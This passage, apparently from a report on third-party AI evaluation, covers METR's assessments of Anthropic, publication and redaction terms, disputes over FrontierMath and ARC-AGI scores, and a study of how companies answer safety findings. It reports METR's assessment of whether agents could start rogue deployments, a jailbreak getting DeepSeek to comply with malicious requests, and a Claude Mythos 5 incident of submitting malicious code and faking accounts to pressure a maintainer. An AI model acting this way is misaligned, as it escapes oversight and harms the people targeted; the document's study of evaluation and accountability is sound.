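| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit the summary | That Anthropic had this right |
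| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted evidence, and where this mattered |

Later terms were not always better for testers. Anthropic could edit METR's text in September 2026, half a year after METR had negotiated a report that no company could block. This may be because a section of a company's own system card is harder to keep independent than a report on the tester's website.

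### The right to leave quietly

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it robust against serious efforts to stop it.

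METR could publish the report without the companies' approval. It gave them a week's notice by sending them a draft, and made minor edits for accuracy in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed the company's approval to publish.

But each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report before asking for that approval, so a company could read METR's findings before deciding whether to stay.

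Suppose six companies join such a project and METR finds serious weaknesses at two. If those two read their private reports and leave, the public report will cover only the four where METR found none. Everything in it may be true, but the industry will look safer than METR's evidence suggests. This is selective reporting of companies instead of benchmarks. Four companies took part in the 2026 report, and readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left.

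METR was unusually frank about the other pressures on it. It said that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected both the silent-exit option and its decisions about which redactions to challenge. It had avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solid enough nor relevant enough to its main conclusions. METR stood by those conclusions, but readers have to take its word that the omitted claims were minor.

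### AEF-1 and the testers' own demands

Outside testers have tried to agree on common terms so that none has to bargain alone. The research nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such testers. Transluce's *Governance* dates the Forum's standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, to December 4, 2025. AEF-1 comes with a checklist that testers can publish alongside their findings, as METR did with the *Frontier Risk Report*.

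Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being tested must not have organisational or financial control over the tester. The tester must disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in the company or employing staff who also work there.

The Forum made more specific demands about publication in September 2026, after several AI companies had called for outside testers to work inside them. Its open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), holds up AEF-1 as an example of the conditions that such work needs. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter asks for these publication terms:

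- The tester keeps full editorial control.
- The tester can publish its findings and evidence, along with its methods, the access it had and the broader terms of the work.
- The company can redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
- Non-disclosure agreements are limited in scope.
- The company cannot retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the tester's funding continues even if it reaches them.

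By this list, a right to edit the tester's summary goes too far, even if the tester approves the result. So does a right to redact any non-public information, because that covers embarrassing facts as well as sensitive ones.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules also have gaps. The checklist's employment question covers only people who work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR correctly answered "No" to the employment question for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, even though one member of its team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job.

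Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. His example shows that AEF-1 is too narrow, but not that METR hid a conflict. He also points out that AEF-1 bars control by the company under test but does not expressly bar control by its competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an AI research company, would assess it from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not stop it from assessing OpenAI.

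Bak-Coleman calls such evaluations "clearly captured". The conflicts he lists are real, and standard practice in medicine would require more disclosure. But he doesn't show that a conflict changed a result, and METR has sometimes judged Anthropic harshly in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions.

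### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

The most ambitious test of these arrangements so far concerned a company rather than a single model. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

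#### What METR saw

Anthropic gave METR data on every main stage of training, including the computing power each used, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access unprecedented. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records of how those models had performed.

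METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR said in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

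METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them. It did so through a summary of the arrangement at the top of the report, a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss, and notes in the text marking other redactions that mattered. Some of the redacted material was hard even to describe without revealing it.

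These notices show roughly how much of the argument is missing. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's overall capability index. METR estimated that since October 2025, AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

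A reader could conclude from these numbers that progress had barely accelerated or that it had almost tripled. METR settled on a factor of about two, partly because of evidence it couldn't publish. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

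Because of the redactions, readers can't repeat the calculation behind the estimate and have to rely on the testimony of people who have seen the data. This doesn't make the estimate wrong, but METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so other experts with the same access might have reached a different figure.

#### A public estimate and a private one

METR published a second document on the same day, about a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. In the public version of that report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that it had exceeded 2 overall.

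METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The measurements were too uncertain for anyone to be confident whether the true figure was above or below 2.

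The difference mattered because Anthropic uses the speed of its research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Only someone who had seen both versions of the report could have noticed how much more certain the public wording was.

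METR had less of this role in earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR found that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. Anthropic's February 2026 report had no specific redactions to judge, but it relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the underlying evidence. A company can thus avoid scrutiny of its redactions by leaving sensitive material out of the report from the start.

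### Why developers want to see reports first

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's alternative is to let outsiders see the information and publish "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. The update, from October 15, also announced that a METR team was getting access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team has six members and that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The November assessment showed that a company without a veto over a report can still keep most of the evidence out of it.

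Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the November redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If faster AI development is dangerous, withholding such details could promote safety. But it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. A time limit like the one the AI Evaluator Forum proposes would help, since training methods that a rival could use today will probably be out of date in a year or two.

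Review before publication can also improve a report. A company will notice if a tester has misread an internal chart or confused two versions of a model. METR corrected its *Frontier Risk Report* after companies commented on the draft. A tester can let the company comment without giving it power over the final wording.

Developers may also share more if they know they can remove sensitive details later. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the November report, but he accepted them if they were necessary to get it. Accepting redactions in exchange for a report is reasonable as long as the tester can say what is missing. If METR had lacked that right, readers of the November report might have taken the AECI figures for its whole case.

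The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. A confidential report could do all of this for the developer, but the public can get the same reassurance only if the report can be published.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published their own findings from testing the other's models. Each company had given the other API access with some safeguards relaxed. The models were already public, so these were not pre-release tests.

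Anthropic and OpenAI each published criticism of the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their error rate low but made them less useful. Both companies also published results that favoured the competitor. For example, Anthropic judged that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models in most of the tests.

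The arrangement had a conflict of interest, because each tester would profit if the other's models looked bad. Each was also the subject of the other's report, which discouraged unfair attacks but may also have discouraged harsh conclusions. The arrangement would fail the AI Evaluator Forum's requirement that frontier AI companies not own or govern the testers.

Yet outsiders could check these findings more easily than METR's, even though METR was more independent. They could try similar prompts on GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4, although not with the safeguards relaxed in the same way, but they cannot repeat METR's analysis of Anthropic's internal training data.

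### Access without usable evidence

By September 2026, leading AI companies had promised outsiders much more access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone is not enough and asks how to make the results of outside evaluations useful.

When METR tested Mythos 5.1, it had access to 212 benchmark scores, but the scores came from Anthropic, and ten business days was not long enough to repeat many of them. If Anthropic had run some tests badly, METR might not have noticed. The assessment of Anthropic's research had a different problem, because the testers had plenty of evidence but could pass on only some of it.

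Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the shortage of shared evidence is especially harmful while the science of AI risk is young. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to game them. Companies rarely make safety claims that are precise and standardised enough for an auditor to verify. She therefore thinks it is too early to rely on testers to "audit" or "verify" safety, and that nobody can develop good standards if safety judgments stay opaque.

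Cotra works at METR, though she was writing in a personal capacity, and her argument applies to METR's own reports. An accountant can give a useful opinion on confidential books because other accountants would mostly apply the same rules. METR had no such rules when it weighed the evidence on Anthropic's research, so the details of its reasoning matter more.

The choice of tester is another weak point. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. This is nearly true of unreleased models, but METR and others have tested released models without being asked. The Federation proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit and fund testers, so that they would risk less by reporting bad results. The Center for Democracy and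 Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

### Governments publish some results and hide others

The US government's testers have been most open about models whose developers had no control over what was published. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

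CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the models, so outsiders who doubted the results could run their own tests. They had some reason for doubt, since the findings suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI. METR also reported on DeepSeek models without the company's involvement. Because the models were openly available, DeepSeek could not control what either tester published.

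American officials have also published results from pre-release tests of American models. In late 2024, CAISI (then under its earlier name) and the UK institute released joint reports on two models that their developers had volunteered for testing, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The 2026 arrangement is much more secret. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government did not publish the framework's terms. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get them.

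The first response, 132 pages long, arrived in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly all the useful content was redacted. The first page showed little except that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer said the group would keep pressing for the framework and expected to agree soon on a schedule for releasing more records.

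In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding the details of the framework. The redactions in METR's November report came with a description of what was missing and how much it mattered. Outsiders know less than that about the federal tests. They don't know whether a company that does badly can stop the government from publishing the result, or whether the government can stop a company from publishing its own.

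## How developers respond to results they dispute

A developer can use review and redaction only before a result comes out. After that, its options depend partly on who controls the page where the result appears. It can:

- correct its own earlier claim
- explain the gap by the test settings or the version of the model
- ask the tester to run the test again
- publish a rival analysis
- change the model
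- remove the score, for example by closing a pull request on Hugging Face
- say nothing

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that can each take a researcher hours or days to solve. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, had put the scores of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini below 2%.

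OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI tested the released model and published a score of about 10% on April 18.

The lower score was less surprising than it seemed. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI's announcement, which drew attention for the higher of its two o3 scores, had included one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%.

#### Why the scores differed

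Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test and could only suggest explanations. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work), allowed more computing power for each answer, or used different problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290.

The model had also changed. The best evidence comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which tested both the December preview and the released o3 on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The preview scored 76% under the Foundation's computing limits and 88% without them. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning and 53% at medium, and it failed to answer most puzzles at high. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and that customers could not use as much computing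 power as the preview had.

The drop on ARC-AGI-1 may overstate the drop in general ability. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model on it directly.

Settings probably affected FrontierMath scores even when the model stayed the same. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that the smaller o3-mini scored 32% in OpenAI's tests at high reasoning effort with tools. Epoch AI got 11% for o3-mini at high effort. Glazer wrote that Epoch AI didn't know how OpenAI had got its higher scores, but was "pretty sure" that the public couldn't reproduce them.

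The choice of problems probably explains less. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If all 180 were among Epoch AI's 290 problems, and the released o3 had solved the same 45 and none of the other 110, it would still have scored 15.5%. This is only a rough guide, because the two sets may not have overlapped completely.

Epoch AI's own settings were also open to criticism. In November 2025, it raised its token limit per problem tenfold because models were increasingly reaching the old one. The choice of how long a model can work can make an outsider's score too low or a developer's too high.

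#### OpenAI owned the questions

A month after the o3 announcement, Epoch AI faced criticism over who had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

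Epoch AI also needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't get permission until just before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them.

OpenAI therefore had access to many of the test's answers before it announced a record on it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the material, but only verbally. Having access does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement. The 10% score isn't evidence either way, because it came from a different model with different settings.

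The 50 withheld solutions made later scores easier to check. If a model had benefited from OpenAI's access, it should do better on problems whose answers OpenAI had than on those whose answers it lacked. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives both scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model:

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI withheld the solutions |
|---|---|---|
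| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% | 55% |

The model did better on problems OpenAI had access to in the easier tiers and worse on those in Tier 4, the hardest, but Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Tier 4 had only 48 problems, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage.

Developers other than OpenAI also fund outside evaluations of their models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Developers had funded some of the outside evaluators that helped assess their models.

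#### What each side conceded

Epoch AI conceded that it had handled the funding badly. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote, "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent." Epoch AI promised to tell contributors and the public about sponsorship and data access from the start, and it now discloses on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

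OpenAI's concession to ARC Prize about the model was in effect an admission that customers should not expect the preview's results. OpenAI did not concede that the preview's scores were wrong. The 25% score may well have been accurate for an unreleased model with a very large computing budget, but it was a poor guide to the product that customers got four months later.

#### What happened to the benchmark

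Both o3 scores came from early versions of FrontierMath. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a major update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Some of o3's recorded failures may therefore have been correct answers to faulty problems, which could have affected both OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's.

By September 2026, models had nearly saturated Tier 4, the hardest tier, which did not exist when OpenAI announced o3. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the tier's 43 problems private, so Astra solved 40 of 41.

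### Correcting a launch announcement

The other models' FrontierMath scores in the Astra announcement changed several times within two days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reconstructed the changes from copies saved by an internet archive. OpenAI first published the post on September 3, withdrew it for reasons it said were unrelated to the scores, and republished it with different numbers. The table shows some of the changes and the scores in a later version of OpenAI's page.

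| Score | First version | After republication | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

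Some changes helped Astra and others helped its rivals, so a deliberate attempt to flatter the model is less likely. But for a while, readers saw Astra beat Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath by almost 20 points instead of ten. Each of the 41 problems is worth 2.4 points, so Fable 5.1's score fell from 36 correct answers to 32. On September 4, its score was 83%, or 34 correct answers.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations "have noise within a few percentage points" and that the changes were meant to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. This explanation fits the coding score's rise from 57.7% to 57.9%, but it fits less well with the drop of nearly ten points for Fable 5.1. OpenAI gave a more specific reason for reconsidering the 11.5% score on ExploitBench: it came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

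The revision lowered Astra's hallucination rate by only 2.2 points, but this cut the rate by half because it was already low. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card did not state how many questions the test contained. The revision would have meant about two fewer errors on a test of 100 questions, which could easily be chance, but 110 fewer on a test of 5,000, which could not easily be explained that way.

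Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores had shifted so close to a launch, because the model and the test settings are often still changing then. He wanted companies to report what had changed about a test whenever they revised a score. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a record of changes, but readers of the announcement had to rely on archived copies and a reporter to learn about changes to it.

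### Publishing a rival analysis

OpenAI responded more openly to GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. On July 29, 2026, it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which argued that the official harness, or scaffold, was holding the model back.

OpenAI's own harness changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and it turned on compaction, which summarises earlier work when a session gets long. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with OpenAI's harness.

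Five weeks later, the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports results with both kinds of harness. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning, at a cost of $19,000. The Foundation kept its own result and also gave readers the figure that OpenAI considered more realistic.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Its results are therefore better for comparing models. A customer who can use the other harness would care more about its 99.9% score, especially since it was also cheaper to achieve.

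OpenAI's launch table listed only Astra's 99.9% score, with a footnote about the harness, alongside 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If Opus 5 ran with the standard harness, Astra's lead on that harness was 32.5 points, less than half the 69.7-point gap in the table. In July, OpenAI had made a good case for its settings, but it should have included both of Astra's scores in the table.

### Asking for another run

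Requests for a rerun are hard to study because a company can make them privately. Epoch AI's July 2025 test of Grok 4 shows why a developer might want one. Network errors and timeouts interrupted eight of the 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI was short of time, so it moved those problems straight to scoring, which usually meant marking them wrong.

Grok 4 scored 2%, or one correct answer. If it had solved all eight interrupted problems in a rerun, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely for a model that solved one of the other 40, but the errors could still have lowered its score by a point or two. Epoch AI published the score with a note about the errors. Grok's developer, xAI, paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits, but Epoch AI kept full editorial control.

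Testers also rerun tests on their own initiative. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It regraded old answers to one and reran the other on every model that had scored above 10%. Only OpenAI models gained from this. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, so the correction could have looked like a favour, but Epoch AI published an explanation naming the models and describing both faults.

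### DeepSeek's silence

DeepSeek does not appear to have published a reply to the US government's September 2025 evaluation, which found its models' safeguards much easier to get around than those of American models. DeepSeek could not remove the result, but it could have disputed the method or published its own results for ordinary use.

Chinese companies seldom publish their own safety results, so they would have little to cite when disputing someone else's. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine companies, including DeepSeek, had released since 2021. Only 31 had a public safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine of those had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

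The companies may have tested their models privately. DeepSeek's silence therefore doesn't show whether it accepted the American finding, rejected it, or saw no benefit in arguing with a foreign government.

### Ranking a service that uses two models

In June 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, objected when Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, ranked a service that falls back on a second model. Claude Fable 5, released that month, works this way.

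The objection makes sense if a leaderboard is supposed to rank individual models, because a combination's score is listed under one name. But customers buy the combination, so its score is relevant to them.

A rival company may also accept a result that combines two models' answers. OpenAI ran its own test of Fable 5.1 for the HealthBench row of its Astra announcement. When Fable refused, OpenAI used Opus 5's answers, as it disclosed in a footnote. OpenAI also included Artificial Analysis's overall index, even though Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on it and Astra scored 61.2.

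Delangue was neither the tester nor the developer of the service, so he could argue in public but had no power over the ranking. The simplest remedy would be for the tester to publish scores with and without the second model, as Vals AI did for Fable 5.

### Accepting the finding

Anthropic did not contest the UK AI Security Institute's findings about a test of Claude Mythos 5 that went wrong in July 2026. The model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October, and Anthropic published its own report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, the same month.

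Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" rather than blaming the test settings, which had internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic and the institute both published their accounts, so readers could compare them without relying on either one's summary of the other's.

### How often companies respond to safety findings

Disputes that reach the press are weak evidence of how developers usually respond. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public responses to the findings of 449 outside evaluation reports on the most advanced AI models. Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026.

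The researchers then narrowed down the findings in stages:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 |
| No specific and proportionate public response | 154 |

To count as adverse, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible safety hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks. The last condition makes the count harder for companies to dismiss, because they had already said they would worry about these kinds of hazards. The researchers also set the significant-risk criteria in advance, so they could not adjust them to get a more striking result.

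The study defined a *specific and proportionate* response as a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed. Of the 179 findings, 154 (86.0%) had no public response that met this definition.

Suppose an outside tester reports that a model gives dangerous laboratory advice when a user writes in a rare language. If the company announces a new filter and credits the report, the finding counts as having a response. It counts as having no response if the company adds the same filter without mentioning the report, or only promises to take safety seriously.

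The researchers also looked for effects on policy and documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. Government pressure therefore did not obviously make up for companies' lack of public responses.

#### Why a missing response does not prove inaction

The 86.0% figure measures what companies said publicly about a finding, which can differ from what they did about it. A company may fix a fault quietly because attackers who learned of it could try to exploit it in other models. It may also have found the fault in its own tests first and have no reason to credit an outsider.

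Some findings lead to changes before release. Apollo Research advised against releasing one version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic released a later version. If Anthropic had left that advice out of its system card, the public would not have seen the finding or the company's response.

A company may also have good grounds to reject a finding. Under the Belfer definition, which requires a mitigation, a careful rebuttal would count the same as no response. OpenAI's analysis of ARC-AGI-3 concerned ability, not safety, but a similar analysis showing that a safety tester used unrealistic settings would not meet the definition. Anthropic's assessment of the UK incident would not meet it either, unless it also documented a specific mitigation.

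A few cases may be due to timing, because a company had at most a few months to respond to an August 2026 report before the study came out.

If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the share with no action would be 43%. The true share could be anywhere from close to zero to 86%, or higher if some of the documented mitigations did not work. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify.

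The study could also make companies look better than they are, because it covers only published findings. Contracts and redactions can keep findings out of public reports, as they did with much of METR's evidence on Anthropic's research. Companies face even less pressure to respond to findings that nobody outside has read.

Still, 154 findings are too many to explain away entirely. A company that has fixed a serious problem usually benefits from announcing the fix, and can often do so without describing the attack. When a company says nothing, its customers have to assume the problem may still be there.

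#### Making companies answer

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They argue that formal rules for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently.

*EvalCards* proposes a simpler step that developers could take on their own. Each report would link to a form for challenging its claims and name the team responsible for replying. Developers would also publish their criteria for reviewing challenges and their deadlines for responding. If they confirmed a fault, they would correct the claim or run further tests. The published deadlines would at least let outsiders tell when a reply was late.

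*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document what it did about a finding and why, and send this to the outside verifier and to the body that oversees the verifier. The verifier would then test the system again to check whether the correction worked and whether it had made anything else worse.

Such a retest would show whether an announced fix works. But the proposal guarantees the full report only to the company and the oversight body. It also calls for anonymous, combined findings about recurring failures, but a customer could not use those to determine whether a particular company had repaired a particular model.

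## Standards and laws on which results must be reported

A developer that leaves out a bad result or ignores an outsider's finding usually breaks no rule. Several groups have written voluntary standards for reporting AI tests, and the EU, California and New York have passed laws that make developers publish some results or send them to a regulator. Most of these rules govern how a developer describes the tests it chooses to report, and few limit what it can leave out.

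### STREAM

In August 2025, researchers from METR, SecureBio, the policy institute GovAI and elsewhere published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. As a warning, they cited the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. After feedback from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies, they settled on 28 criteria in six categories:

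| Category | Criteria | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What score would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability? |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions does the test contain? |
| Model elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | 3 | Which safeguards were on during the test? |
| Model performance | 3 | How many runs does the score cover? |
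| Baseline performance | 5 | How did human experts do on the same test? |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What result would have changed the developer's conclusion? |

A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing for the rest. For example, a report that gives a score with a 95% confidence interval gets half a point for reporting uncertainty, and the full point if it also states how many runs the score covers. Only 20 of the 28 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, because six are about graders and two are about missing baselines.

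Several criteria in the standard make selective reporting harder. One requires the developer to publish results under major, safety-relevant variations, such as weaker safeguards or extra tools, or to state that it ran no such tests. In the standard's invented example, a model averages 47.3% under normal conditions and 63.7% when the developer adds supporting software, allows more computing power and takes the best of five answers. A developer that published only the lower figure would not get the point for this criterion.

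The developer must also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For full credit, it must say whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider. Registration makes it harder for the developer to change the threshold after seeing the scores.

Some details of these tests are too dangerous to publish. STREAM lets a developer omit them without lowering its score if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides an attestation about them. Readers then know that details are missing and that an outsider has seen them. The developer can choose the outsider, so how much this should reassure readers depends on who was chosen.

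A developer can still leave a whole test out of its report, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the test can't object to its absence. The criterion on overall conclusions comes closest to covering this, because for full credit the developer must briefly describe the other important evidence behind its judgment. STREAM's sample answer mentions 12 threat scenarios that the imaginary developer had tested but considered too hazardous to report in detail. But the developer decides which evidence is important enough to describe.

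STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the developer described it well.

### Audit cards, EvalCards and a note from government institutes

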